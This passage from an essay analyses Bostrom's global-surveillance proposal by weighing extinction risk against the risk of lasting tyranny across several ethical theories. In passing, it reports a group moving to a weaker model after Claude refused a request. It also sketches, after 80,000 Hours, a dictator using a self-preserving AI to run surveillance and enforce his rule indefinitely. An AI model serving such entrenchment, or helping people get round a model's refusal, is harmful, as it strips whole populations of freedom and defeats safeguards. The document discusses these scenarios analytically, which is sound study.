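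The rarity of attackers makes the officer's job harder. Suppose the software flags 99 per cent of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag eight million innocent people, about a thousand for each real attacker, and miss 80 attackers, who could destroy 80 cities in the "easy nukes" world. These error rates are invented, but the arithmetic is similar for any rare target, so *e* depends on how well people can sort the flagged cases in the time available.

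### What cheaper protections leave for surveillance to do

Surveillance should be credited only with the risk it removes beyond what milder measures would remove. If those measures removed three-fifths of the risk in the running example, *a* would fall from 5 to 2 while *b* stayed at 1, and surveillance would only break even if *m* equaled *g*.

RAND's analysts propose nine overlapping defences against biological attack, because an attacker has to complete many steps and can fail at any of them. One is to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since the combined data can reveal a pattern that no single organisation could see. This would monitor transactions rather than everybody's daily life. ScholarPeer reports that some of the nine defences would work less well without other countries' cooperation, and that the most difficult would take over four years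 to put in place. Voluntary checks can also be evaded. When Claude, Anthropic's model, refused one of the requests that Gounder describes, the group took it to a model with weaker safeguards.

Unlike any kind of monitoring, vaccines and protective equipment work no matter who released the pathogen, including a state or a careless laboratory. But they can arrive too late. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and masks help only if somebody has stockpiled them beforehand. Neither would help against a bomb made of glass and batteries. How much *a* is left for surveillance therefore depends on what the black ball turns out to be. Biology is the field with the most evidence of danger, but it also has the most substitutes for surveillance.

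In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković criticizes him for treating invention as a lottery and then policing the results. Ćirković argues that researchers should instead map the space of possible technologies, identify the dangerous ones (Bostrom's "black balls") before anyone invents them, and leave them uninvented. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because a rough map of how the parts depend on each other is enough. The comparison makes the proposal look easier than it is, because mechanics work on machines that somebody designed and documented. A map good enough to mark the dangerous inventions would also show an attacker where to look.

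### How past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks whether twentieth-century totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. Later estimates of *b* draw on his account of durable dictatorship.

Caplan thinks the world was mostly lucky that past totalitarian regimes fell or softened. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their systems softened afterwards because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Policy failure doesn't explain the change, since communist rule was at its most secure while it was starving millions.

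The unwillingness came largely from the party elite's contact with freer and richer countries. A regime could cut that contact, as North Korea did, but a closed country stops learning, falls behind its rivals and may eventually become easy to conquer. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world government would not face it, and neither would a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*.

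Caplan writes that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because ordinary dissidents were never the main threat. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan sees more danger to such a regime from a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party. If he is right, most of *b* comes from the global governance in Bostrom's proposal and little from the tags.

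Recent technology may undermine that argument. Caplan had in mind something like Orwell's telescreen, backed by human police, though he allowed that brain scans or a leader who never aged might solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours adds a route that he didn't consider. A dictator could direct an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's goals after his death, give it control of the army and the police, and use error correction and backup copies to keep its aims from drifting. The AI would then run the surveillance network permanently, and the regime would not depend on successors who shared its beliefs.

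The present use of AI for surveillance is weaker evidence. Anthropic lists surveillance among the seven kinds of misuse it disrupted, alongside scams and cyberattacks, so people are already trying to use general-purpose models for it. In those cases a private company could refuse, but a government running its own model would not face that obstacle. Nor would it need the accuracy that Bostrom's system needs. A regime that jails a few thousand dissidents a year can tolerate missing most dissidents and arresting many innocent people, and the mistaken arrests may even add to the fear, whereas a system that has to stop mass murder cannot miss anyone. A half-built Panopticon could therefore have a substantial *b* while its *a* was still close to zero.

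There is also a tension between *a* and *b* in the design itself. Bostrom's proposal needs every country to take part, while Caplan thinks countries that stay different protect against tyranny. A treaty under which independent democracies each ran their own system might keep some of that variety, if people could still see, and move to, countries where the state used its powers less. But any country that offered this alternative by not watching its citizens would leave a gap in the protection against extinction.

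### Guesses at the chance of lasting tyranny

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

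| Estimate | Chance as given | Period | Roughly, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, overall | 5% | 1,000 years | 0.5% |
| Caplan, number of countries does not fall | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.01% |
| Caplan, one country remains | 25% | 1,000 years | 2.8% |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | about a century | 0.3% |

The last column assumes a constant risk over the period. None of these figures is based on measurement. Caplan speaks of "guesswork", and he wrote in a post on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. The table does show how much depends on political structure. Caplan's estimate rises 250-fold between a world of many countries and a world of one, far more than it changes with technology. Cheap genetic screening for personality, for instance, takes it to 3 per cent if parents control the screening and to 10 per cent if governments regulate it heavily.

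If the Panopticon led to a single world government, Caplan's figures would put *b* at 20 percentage points over a thousand years compared with his overall estimate, and at almost 25 compared with a world whose countries stay separate. Replacing the 0.5 per cent risk of tyranny per century in the previous section's permanent system with his 2.8 per cent cuts the expected number of good centuries from 66 to 25 and raises the chance of ending in tyranny from 33 to 74 per cent. The system would then be the better choice only if tyranny lasted less than about 2,200 years on average, instead of 17,500.

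The three-step estimate gives a lower but still uncomfortable range for *b*. A working surveillance system would supply much of the technology that entrenchment requires. If the first factor rose from 25 per cent to 100 and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 0.3 per cent to 1.25, and *b* would be about 0.9, close to the standing example. If control of the system also raised a ruler's chance of success from 5 per cent to 20, *b* would be about 4.7. The same *a* of 5 points is well above the first value of *b* but only slightly above the second.

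### The case for building early

These comparisons leave out Bostrom's point that a careful early system might prevent a reckless one. If he is right, they should use the difference between the two systems' risks of capture.

Suppose a careful system has a 2 per cent chance of capture and a crude one built in a panic has a 20 per cent chance. If *q* is the probability of such a panic, then *b* is 2 − 20*q* percentage points, which is negative whenever *q* is above a tenth. Someone who thinks a black ball fairly likely could therefore conclude that early surveillance lowers the risks of both tyranny and extinction. Views based only on these two outcomes would then give no reason to oppose it.

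But a crisis would also put pressure on the careful system. The cameras would already be in place, and a panicked government could quickly suspend the rules. If it did so half the time, early building would prevent only half the crude systems, and *q* would have to exceed a fifth. If it always did so, early building would prevent none of them, and *b* would be 2 points whatever the value of *q*. The pre-emption argument therefore depends on safeguards that can withstand the same pressure that would have produced the crude system.

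The risk of false alarms also counts against building surveillance early. Caplan concludes from the twentieth century that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. He worries most that exaggerated fears of doom will lead people to create a world government that then turns totalitarian. He grants that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but people who build surveillance early must decide before they know whether that is true.

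Caplan reports in a footnote that Bostrom also put a political version of the argument to him, in which a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answers that any world government will probably begin democratically, and that the danger is what it becomes once no outside world is left as a safety valve. He doubts that one country could use a technological breakthrough to subjugate the rest, because rivals would catch up too quickly. 80,000 Hours takes that possibility more seriously in the case of advanced AI. If 80,000 Hours is right, the world without surveillance is more dangerous than Caplan supposed, and *b* shrinks for a reason unrelated to safeguards.

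Structured transparency, Bostrom's answer to how safeguards could hold, relies on the parties who must consent being independent of each other. If three bodies must all consent before anyone sees a recording, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1 per cent. If whatever corrupts one also corrupts the others, the chance is still 10 per cent. Totalitarian movements corrupt institutions together. Caplan quotes a standard list of their features that begins with an official ideology and a single party dominating the state, and such a party aims to stop courts, ministries and newspapers from being independent of each other.

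Engineers can make collusion harder, for example by splitting an encryption key among people in different countries so that no government holds enough pieces to use it. This helps much more against a domestic coup than against a world government. It also reduces *a*, because each additional consent takes time and the people the system is meant to stop may need only minutes. Nobody has run such a design at close to the necessary scale, so the size of the reduction in *b* is as much a guess as *b* itself.

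### Tyranny and the supply of attackers

So far *a* and *b* have been separate quantities, but Ćirković argues that a rise in one can reduce the other. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Gradually tightening surveillance would create creeping totalitarianism, which would produce more people who want to destroy everything, and their number would seem to justify still more surveillance.

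Under Bostrom's assumption about how many attackers it would take to destroy civilization, doubling or halving the number of would-be destroyers would shift the risk by only 5 to 10 percentage points. A system that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers would reduce the number who got through by two powers of ten. Tyranny would have to multiply the attackers tenfold to cancel half of that benefit, and a hundredfold to cancel all of it. If the system stopped only nine in ten, a tenfold increase would cancel the whole benefit.

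We don't know whether any real regime would have this effect. Ćirković cites a novel and a tradition of writing on the death-worship of totalitarian movements, but no data on what led actual mass murderers to kill. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideology rather than by a regime. The mechanism is plausible for people whose families a regime has destroyed, but a regime with total surveillance is also well placed to find those people before they act.

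Caplan also describes how tyranny could either raise or lower the risk of extinction. People in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, so their leaders miss disasters that others can see coming, as Stalin did when he ignored the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such states are good at what brute force and concentrated resources can achieve, and Stalin's bomb project moved very quickly. A regime that captured the Panopticon might therefore be good at finding bomb-makers but bad at noticing that its own laboratories were unsafe.

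Ćirković concludes from his version that resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising its victims would reduce the apocalyptic residual without increasing *b*. He proposes these measures in addition to Bostrom's policies, and concedes in a footnote that something like the Panopticon may be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

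## Total utilitarianism

Deciding whether to build the system requires a judgment of how good or bad each possible future would be, in addition to estimates of *a* and *b*. Total utilitarians judge each future by its total well-being, counting suffering as a negative amount. Because they count every future person equally, their view provides the best-known argument for accepting almost any present sacrifice to prevent extinction.

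### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

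Pettigrew supposes that the smaller war cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, that humanity recovers within a thousand years, and that it then stays at 10 billion for the rest of the billion years. On these assumptions, the war eliminates just under 8,000 billion years of human life, and extinction eliminates more than 9 billion billion, over a million times as many.

A total utilitarian cares about devastation mainly because it might lead to extinction. On Pettigrew's figures, if one in a thousand devastating wars ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would account for more than 99 per cent of the expected loss.

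### From astronomical value to surveillance

The case for surveillance builds on this comparison with four premises:

1. The future could contain an astronomical number of people with good lives.
2. Their well-being matters as much as ours, however far off they are.
3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
4. Surveillance would lower the chance of extinction, if only slightly.

If all four are true, the expected benefit outweighs almost any cost that falls only on people alive now.

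The population estimates are very large even on cautious assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assumes a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, with ten billion lives a century. That chance alone gives an expected 100 trillion future people. When they allow for space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least a trillion trillion. Greaves and Tarsney give ten million billion as a typical lower-end figure in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. The second premise is the moral claim, made by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

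Suppose the system reduced the value of life by a tenth for eight billion people for a century. The loss would be 80 billion years of good life, or about a billion lives of eighty years. With ten million billion lives at stake, reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten million would make up for this loss. The running example assumes a reduction of five percentage points.

The argument is much weaker in Thorstad's model, where a constant high risk keeps the future short. It also covers only temporary costs, because a permanent loss of quality would grow with the size of the future just as the benefit does.

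### The same sum for tyranny

During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under Soviet domination or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought the question too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignored how nuclear war would affect future generations. Counting those generations makes not only extinction but also permanent tyranny look much worse.

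A regime that ruled ten billion people a century for a billion years would have a hundred million billion subjects. It would take away the good lives people would have had in a free society, and it might replace them with miserable ones. If a one-in-ten-million cut in the chance of extinction is worth a billion present lives, a one-in-ten-million rise in the chance of a miserable tyranny on the same scale is worse than losing a billion present lives. The size of the future is therefore a reason to give it priority over the present, but not a reason to choose surveillance. It multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves the break-even ratio of 1 + *m*/*g*.

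Bostrom argued that total utilitarians who are neutral about risk should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Since entrenched totalitarianism counts as an existential catastrophe, Maxipok favours surveillance whenever *a* is greater than *b*, which treats tyranny as exactly as bad as extinction. Forethought rejects the assumption behind the rule, because a society under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted.

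### Cruel and tolerable regimes

Tyranny can therefore be better or worse than extinction for a total utilitarian. A regime might torture its subjects, or it might feed, house and entertain them and only prevent them from ever changing anything. If a regime is worth a fraction *x* of a good future, *m* is −*x*·*g* and the break-even ratio is 1 − *x*.

| Regime | Value | Break-even ratio | Points of tyranny accepted per point of extinction averted |
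|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as the good future is good | −*g* | 2 | up to 0.5 |
| Lives no better than not existing | 0 | 1 | up to 1 |
| Tolerable lives, no way to change course | 0.5*g* | 0.5 | up to 2 |
| Lives nearly as good as in freedom | 0.9*g* | 0.1 | up to 10 |

In the standing example, a total utilitarian who expected a dictatorship to be the tolerable regime would let the chance of permanent dictatorship rise from 1 per cent to almost 11 per cent if that cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Some readers will find this consequence absurd enough to refute the view.

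But the trade is no more absurd than the valuation behind it. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), defines quantities of value by gambles. A future is worth half as much as an excellent one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the excellent future and extinction. So anyone who values the tolerable tyranny at 0.5*g* must consider it a fair exchange for that coin toss. Anyone who would rather toss the coin values the tyranny at less than 0.5*g*, which raises the break-even ratio.

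The objection has more force against the way total utilitarians reach the valuation, because they count freedom only as far as it affects somebody's well-being. If well-being is pleasure, little would be lost under a regime that kept its subjects cheerful. If well-being also includes autonomy and knowledge, every life under the regime is worse. On either account, it does not matter in itself that the society as a whole can never change course. Parfit described another group who would also think extinction the worst of crimes, but who care little about the sum of happiness and instead value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. A comfortable tyranny that could never change would end moral progress and perhaps most art, so for them it could be almost as bad as extinction, with a break-even ratio near 1.

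Permanence matters to total utilitarians indirectly, because a society that cannot change cannot improve or grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilization confined to the solar system. If the free future would spread through the galaxy and the tyranny would stay in the solar system, *x* is close to zero however pleasant the regime. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the Forethought paper, argued that most lasting lock-ins would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. A tolerable tyranny worth less than 0.1*g* has a break-even ratio above 0.9, so the two-for-one trade no longer holds.

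A regime could also expand the population, which makes the view harder to defend. Suppose a free society would have ten billion people, while a dictator would force the population up to thirty billion, each with a life half as good. Total well-being is then 1.5 times as large under the dictator, and the break-even ratio is −0.5. Surveillance would be worth building even if it raised the chance of extinction by up to half a percentage point for each percentage point it added to the chance of tyranny, because total utilitarianism ranks the tyranny as the better future. This is a political form of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. Parfit found this unacceptable but never found a theory that avoided it without other unacceptable results. A total utilitarian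 has to accept the conclusion or stop ranking outcomes by total well-being alone.

A cruel regime can also have a positive total value. Suppose it tortures one subject in a thousand, and each tortured life is a hundred times as bad as a good life is good. If everyone else lives half as well as free people would, the regime is still worth about 0.4*g*. But uncertainty about how cruel a regime would be can greatly lower the expected value of tyranny. With a nine-in-ten chance of the tolerable regime and a one-in-ten chance of one whose misery is ten times as great as the good future's happiness, that expected value is −0.55*g*. The break-even ratio is then 1.55, three times as high as for the tolerable regime alone. A total utilitarian judging a would-be dictator therefore mostly needs to know how likely the worst case is.

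### Whether survival is good

The argument so far assumes that *g* is positive, so that a long free future would be better than none. Greaves and Tarsney state this as an assumption of the standard argument. It is less certain once the sum includes every being that can suffer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries. Digital minds could raise the stakes much further, because if computers can one day host conscious beings, those beings may vastly outnumber humans, and their owners may treat them as people now treat software.

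If the suffering of animals and digital minds subtracts the same amount *c* from the value of every future in which humanity survives, free or not, the break-even ratio becomes (*g* + *m*)/(*g* − *c*). With *m* = *g*, the ratio rises from 2 when *c* is zero to 4 when *c* is half of *g*. When *c* is three-fifths of *g*, it reaches 5, the ratio of *a* to *b* in the standing example, and surveillance stops being worthwhile. If *c* is larger than *g*, preventing extinction does harm. The assumption that *c* is the same in every surviving future may be wrong, since a dictator could abolish factory farming or greatly expand it.

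One reason for optimism is that Forethought expects some people in the future to try to create as much good as possible, and far fewer to try to create as much bad. But suffering can also come from indifference, which is much more common than malice. Animals suffer on factory farms because people want cheap meat, not because anyone wants them to suffer. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we appear to be significantly or even completely ignorant of whether the long-term future has positive net value. If he is right, total utilitarians do not know the sign of *g* and cannot calculate a break-even ratio.

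### Quality against survival

Doubts like these have led several longtermists, who think that effects on the distant future matter most, to give less priority to preventing extinction. The essay *The Future Might Not Be So Great* proposes shifting resources towards "quality risks", which threaten how well future individuals live rather than whether they exist. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a significant shift over the past few years towards risks other than extinction. She suggests that faster AI progress and worries about American government may explain it, though some of the causes may be sociological.

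In *Better Futures*, MacAskill makes a numerical case for improving the quality of the future. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilization achieves on average 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, then removing all the risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of that best value (20 points of probability times a tenth). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. He also thinks work on quality is more neglected, but he is unsure how much anyone can achieve by it, so he concludes only that it is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival.

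The factor of 36 measures how much room there is for improvement, so it counts against surveillance only if surveillance would stop humanity from making that improvement. Suppose a free civilization has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a near-best future, and otherwise achieves almost nothing by comparison. Removing a 20 per cent extinction risk would multiply expected value by 1.25. That whole gain would be lost if constant observation suppressed enough dissent and experiment to cut the one-in-ten chance to less than 8 per cent.

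An effect of that size is plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often nobody at the time saw these as wrong. A slaveholding state that could watch everyone could have stopped every escape and every secret meeting. The danger is that a system built to enforce laws that almost everyone supports would also enforce laws that later generations would have repealed.

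A temporary regime could also lead to this harm. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to hold it for twenty more, and within those twenty years gains AI that can enforce his rule indefinitely. The paper also proposes clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Under such a clause, governments would have to agree to continue a surveillance system rather than to end it, but the clause would bind only a government that still obeyed the treaty.

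MacAskill also argues that interventions that prevent catastrophes tend to save worlds with less valuable futures. In his illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best, while a badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. Someone who learns that an intervention has just prevented a catastrophe should be 95 per cent sure of being in the badly run world. The expected value of the rescued future is 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the 10 per cent average across the two worlds.

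Moving one point from extinction to the good future is worth *g*. If the same discount applied in the standing example with *m* = *g*, averting five points of extinction would be worth 0.95*g* instead of 5*g*. The added point of tyranny subtracts 2*g*, so surveillance would do more harm than good. Even if capture also happened mostly in badly run worlds, where tyranny displaces less value, the loss would be about 1.2*g*, still more than the gain. The discount is probably too steep for Bostrom's kind of danger, because a lone attacker with an easy bomb could destroy a well-run world too. But some discount seems right, since a world that the system saves is also one that many people want to destroy.

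### Very small probabilities

With so much at stake, even tiny changes in probability can determine a decision. In Pettigrew's example, a donor could buy mosquito nets with a 90 per cent chance of saving ten children, for an expected gain of 630 years of life. The same money could instead lower the chance of extinction by one in a million billion, for an expected gain of about 9,000 years.

By this reasoning, someone who put the chance of a black ball at one in a million could still support surveillance that took a tenth of the value out of everybody's life for a century. Most people would call that fanatical. MacAskill describes the general form of this problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On the total view, a 99.99999 per cent chance of extreme suffering in a billion billion galaxies is better than the certainty of bliss in a billion galaxies, as long as the remaining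 chance is of something good enough.

The chances in the standing example are whole percentage points, so it does not depend on fanaticism. The difficulty arises for people who doubt the vulnerable world hypothesis but want to build the system just in case, because they also have to count the equally small chance that it produces an endless tyranny. At one in a million, nobody can tell whether *a* is five times as large as *b* or a fifth as large, so the decision would rest on the ratio of two numbers that no evidence supports.

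Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good a future can be, so that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can't justify a certain large loss. But a lower limit on badness is much harder to believe, because ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. If *g* is capped and *m* is not, the break-even ratio can rise without limit, and a fanatical fear of tyranny replaces the fanatical concern about extinction. Forethought calculates that if a good society in one solar system already came close to the upper limit, a one in ten billion trillion chance that the future would use all accessible resources for torment would make human survival bad on average.

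MacAskill's Saturation View values variety, which caps how much both good and bad experiences can count. Each new experience adds less if many similar ones already exist. A tyranny that imposed one way of life on everyone would lose value on this view even if its subjects were content, whereas the total view treats uniformity as harmless. But the same rule applies to suffering, so a regime that inflicted the same torment for a million years would do less and less additional harm. MacAskill concedes that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are "hard to stomach".

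### If merely possible people count for little

Many people reject the premise that preventing a good life is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, criticises one argument against extinction for assuming, without support, that coming into existence is an important benefit.

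Extinction is then bad mainly because it kills everyone alive at the time. That loss is still enormous, and it would be enough to justify the financial cost of surveillance. Using the American government's figure of about US$10 million for a statistical life, MacAskill finds that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them by 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom's system would cost the whole world roughly that much for a year.

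The loss of freedom is harder to justify on person-affecting views. Suppose people now alive have forty years left on average. If surveillance cuts extinction risk by 5 points over a century, it cuts the risk within their lifetimes by about 2 points, and a disaster would on average take half their remaining years. The system is therefore worth about 1 per cent of the value of the rest of their lives, and anybody who would give up more than that to avoid wearing a camera should refuse it. A total utilitarian would accept a loss many times larger if it lasted only a century. But person-affecting views give surveillance more credit for preventing lesser disasters. A war that kills 99 per cent of people is almost as bad for those now alive as one that kills everybody, so the calculation should include disasters that humanity would survive. If those are much more likely than extinction, the case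 for surveillance could be stronger than the 1 per cent suggests.

A strict person-affecting view gives no weight to how long a tolerable tyranny lasts, just as it gives none to how long a good future lasts. Decisions on this scale change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a world under tyranny would contain different people from a free one. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. If those later people had lives worth living, the regime would not be worse for them, because without it they would never have existed. The view can object to the tyranny on behalf of people alive when it begins, but it offers little basis for objecting on behalf of the next million generations. Parfit thought there must be a moral objection to policies like this, but he admitted that he could not explain it.

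Cruel tyranny is different, because many people who see no reason to create a happy child see a strong reason not to create one who would only suffer. On this view, extinction harms only the present generation, while an endless cruel regime harms everybody ever born into it. *g* is then modest, *m* is astronomical, and almost no reduction in extinction risk could justify an added point of tyranny risk. Antinatalists, as Roberts describes them, go further and hold that choosing extinction would be obligatory, even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off.

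## Suffering-focused views

Total utilitarians believe that enough happiness makes up for any amount of suffering. People with suffering-focused views either require much more happiness to make up for the same suffering or deny that happiness can make up for it. All of them would judge a cruel tyranny far worse than extinction, but they disagree about what could justify a small risk of tyranny. Some also doubt that preventing extinction is good in itself.

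### Giving suffering extra weight

The mildest suffering-focused view adds up wellbeing as total utilitarianism does, but multiplies all suffering by some factor greater than one. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, supports this kind of priority with a thought experiment about surgery. It compares an anaesthetic with a drug that would produce pleasure exactly as intense as the pain the anaesthetic would prevent. Anyone who would rather give the anaesthetic gives that suffering more weight than the pleasure.

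The main objection is that this preference may reflect only human biology. Lukas Gloor, who has analysed what suffering-focused views imply in practice, considers an evolutionary explanation in which natural selection probably acted more strongly against animals giving themselves endless pleasure than against animals tormenting themselves. If so, the worst pains may exceed the best pleasures only in brains like ours, and future technology could create happiness that deserves equal weight. Gloor also takes seriously the opposite view that creating happiness would never be as urgent as preventing agony, however intense the happiness.

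Suppose a tyranny would be as miserable as the good future is happy, and misery counts 100 times as much as happiness. Then *m* is 100*g*, and surveillance is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 101 percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of tyranny. In the standing example, it lowers the chance of extinction by 5 points and raises the chance of tyranny by 1, a ratio of 5. Removing the whole 10 per cent risk of extinction would raise the ratio only to 10. If *a* stayed at 5 points, *b* would have to be below about 0.05 of a point, or one chance in two thousand.

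The same factor also lowers *g*, because even a good future contains some suffering. If that future had one unit of suffering for every 200 units of happiness, a weight of 100 would halve its value, and the break-even ratio would rise to 201. If it had one unit of suffering for every 100 units of happiness, it would be worth no more than extinction.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

On a lexical view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness makes up for it. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this conclusion follows from principles that many people find plausible. The argument in *The weight of suffering* has two key premises, along with some structural ones:

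1. Some group of people with terrible lives is worse than any number of people whose lives are only slightly not worth living.
2. Adding happy people makes an outcome worse if enough people whose lives are not worth living come with them.

By the second premise, adding any number of happy people together with enough slightly bad lives would be worse than adding nobody. By the first, some fixed group of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. No number of happy people can therefore compensate for that group. A total utilitarian would reject the first premise, because on that view enough slightly bad lives are worse in total than any fixed number of terrible ones.

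Lexical views have trouble drawing the line between pains that nothing can outweigh and pains that enough happiness can. In a series of pains, each barely milder than the one before, the line must fall between two pains that barely differ. These views also seem to imply that an empty universe is better than a near-perfect paradise that contains one small hell. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) responds to this objection by comparing it with the repugnant conclusions of rival views. A total utilitarian, for example, must prefer a world in which billions are tortured to a perfect one, as long as the first also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Giving suffering a finite extra weight only raises the number of barely good lives required.

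If extinction is valued at zero, a lexical view rejects surveillance whenever *b* is above zero, however large *a* is. The value of the good future matters only to break ties. Strictly, the view should also count the agony of the plague or nuclear war that causes extinction, but this changes little in the standing example. If everyone alive suffered terribly for a week before dying, the 5-point cut in extinction risk would prevent an expected 400 million weeks of agony. A one-point increase in the risk of a regime that tormented ten billion people for eighty years would add about 400 billion expected weeks.

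### No value in creating happy people

Someone can weigh happiness and suffering equally within a life and still accept the Asymmetry, the person-affecting idea that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one has no value. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes this position from views that give suffering priority in general. One reason to hold it is that calling a lifeless planet a disaster seems unreasonable, as Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

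The standard objection concerns consistency. If adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and adding a different person with a wonderful life does the same, then both resulting worlds are exactly as good as the original, and so as good as each other. But the world with the wonderful life seems better.

On this view, if extinction took twenty years from each of eight billion people, *g* would be 160 billion years of good life. A regime that kept ten billion people in misery for a thousand years would cause ten trillion years of bad life. If a bad year is as bad as a good year is good, *m* is about 62 times *g*, and the break-even ratio is about 63. This ratio rises the longer the regime lasts.

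Others go further and deny that happiness has any value beyond the absence of something bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* attributes such views to Epicurus, Arthur Schopenhauer and strands of Buddhism. On these views, the best possible future is no better than an empty one, so surveillance is worth having only for the deaths and suffering it prevents.

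### Misery without a dictator

Entrenched totalitarianism is only one way for the future to go badly. An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. A mostly happy future can still include such suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with ten trillion trillion unhappy beings and ten billion times as many happy ones. They count the event that creates the unhappy beings as an s-risk but not necessarily an existential risk.

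DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental ones are side effects, as when a civilization relies on the labour of digital minds that can suffer, or simulates evolution in enough detail to reproduce the pain of living things. Agential ones are deliberate, such as those caused by a sadistic ruler or by a war in which each side threatens atrocities. Natural ones happen without anyone's action, for example if many other planets have wild animals that suffer as those on Earth do. Surveillance could prevent at most some of the agential ones. The officials running it would not intervene against suffering they considered normal, just as governments now license factory farms.

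So survival carries its own risk. Let *h* be the chance that humanity, if it survives, ends in vast misery as bad as the cruel tyranny. Survival is then worth (1 − *h*)·*g* − *h*·*m*, which is positive only if

*h* < *g*/(*g* + *m*).

The threshold is 1 divided by the break-even ratio. When *m* is 99*g*, it is 1 per cent.

This condition applies even to a surveillance system that nobody could capture. If the system saves humanity in *a* per cent of cases, and a fraction *h* of those rescued futures end in misery, the chance of misery rises by *a*·*h* percentage points. The ratio of benefit to harm cannot exceed 1/*h* unless surveillance also prevents misery in some other way. If *h* is 2 per cent, the best possible ratio is 50. Someone with *m* at 99*g* needs a ratio of 100, so they would reject the system because keeping humanity going raises the chance of misery too much.

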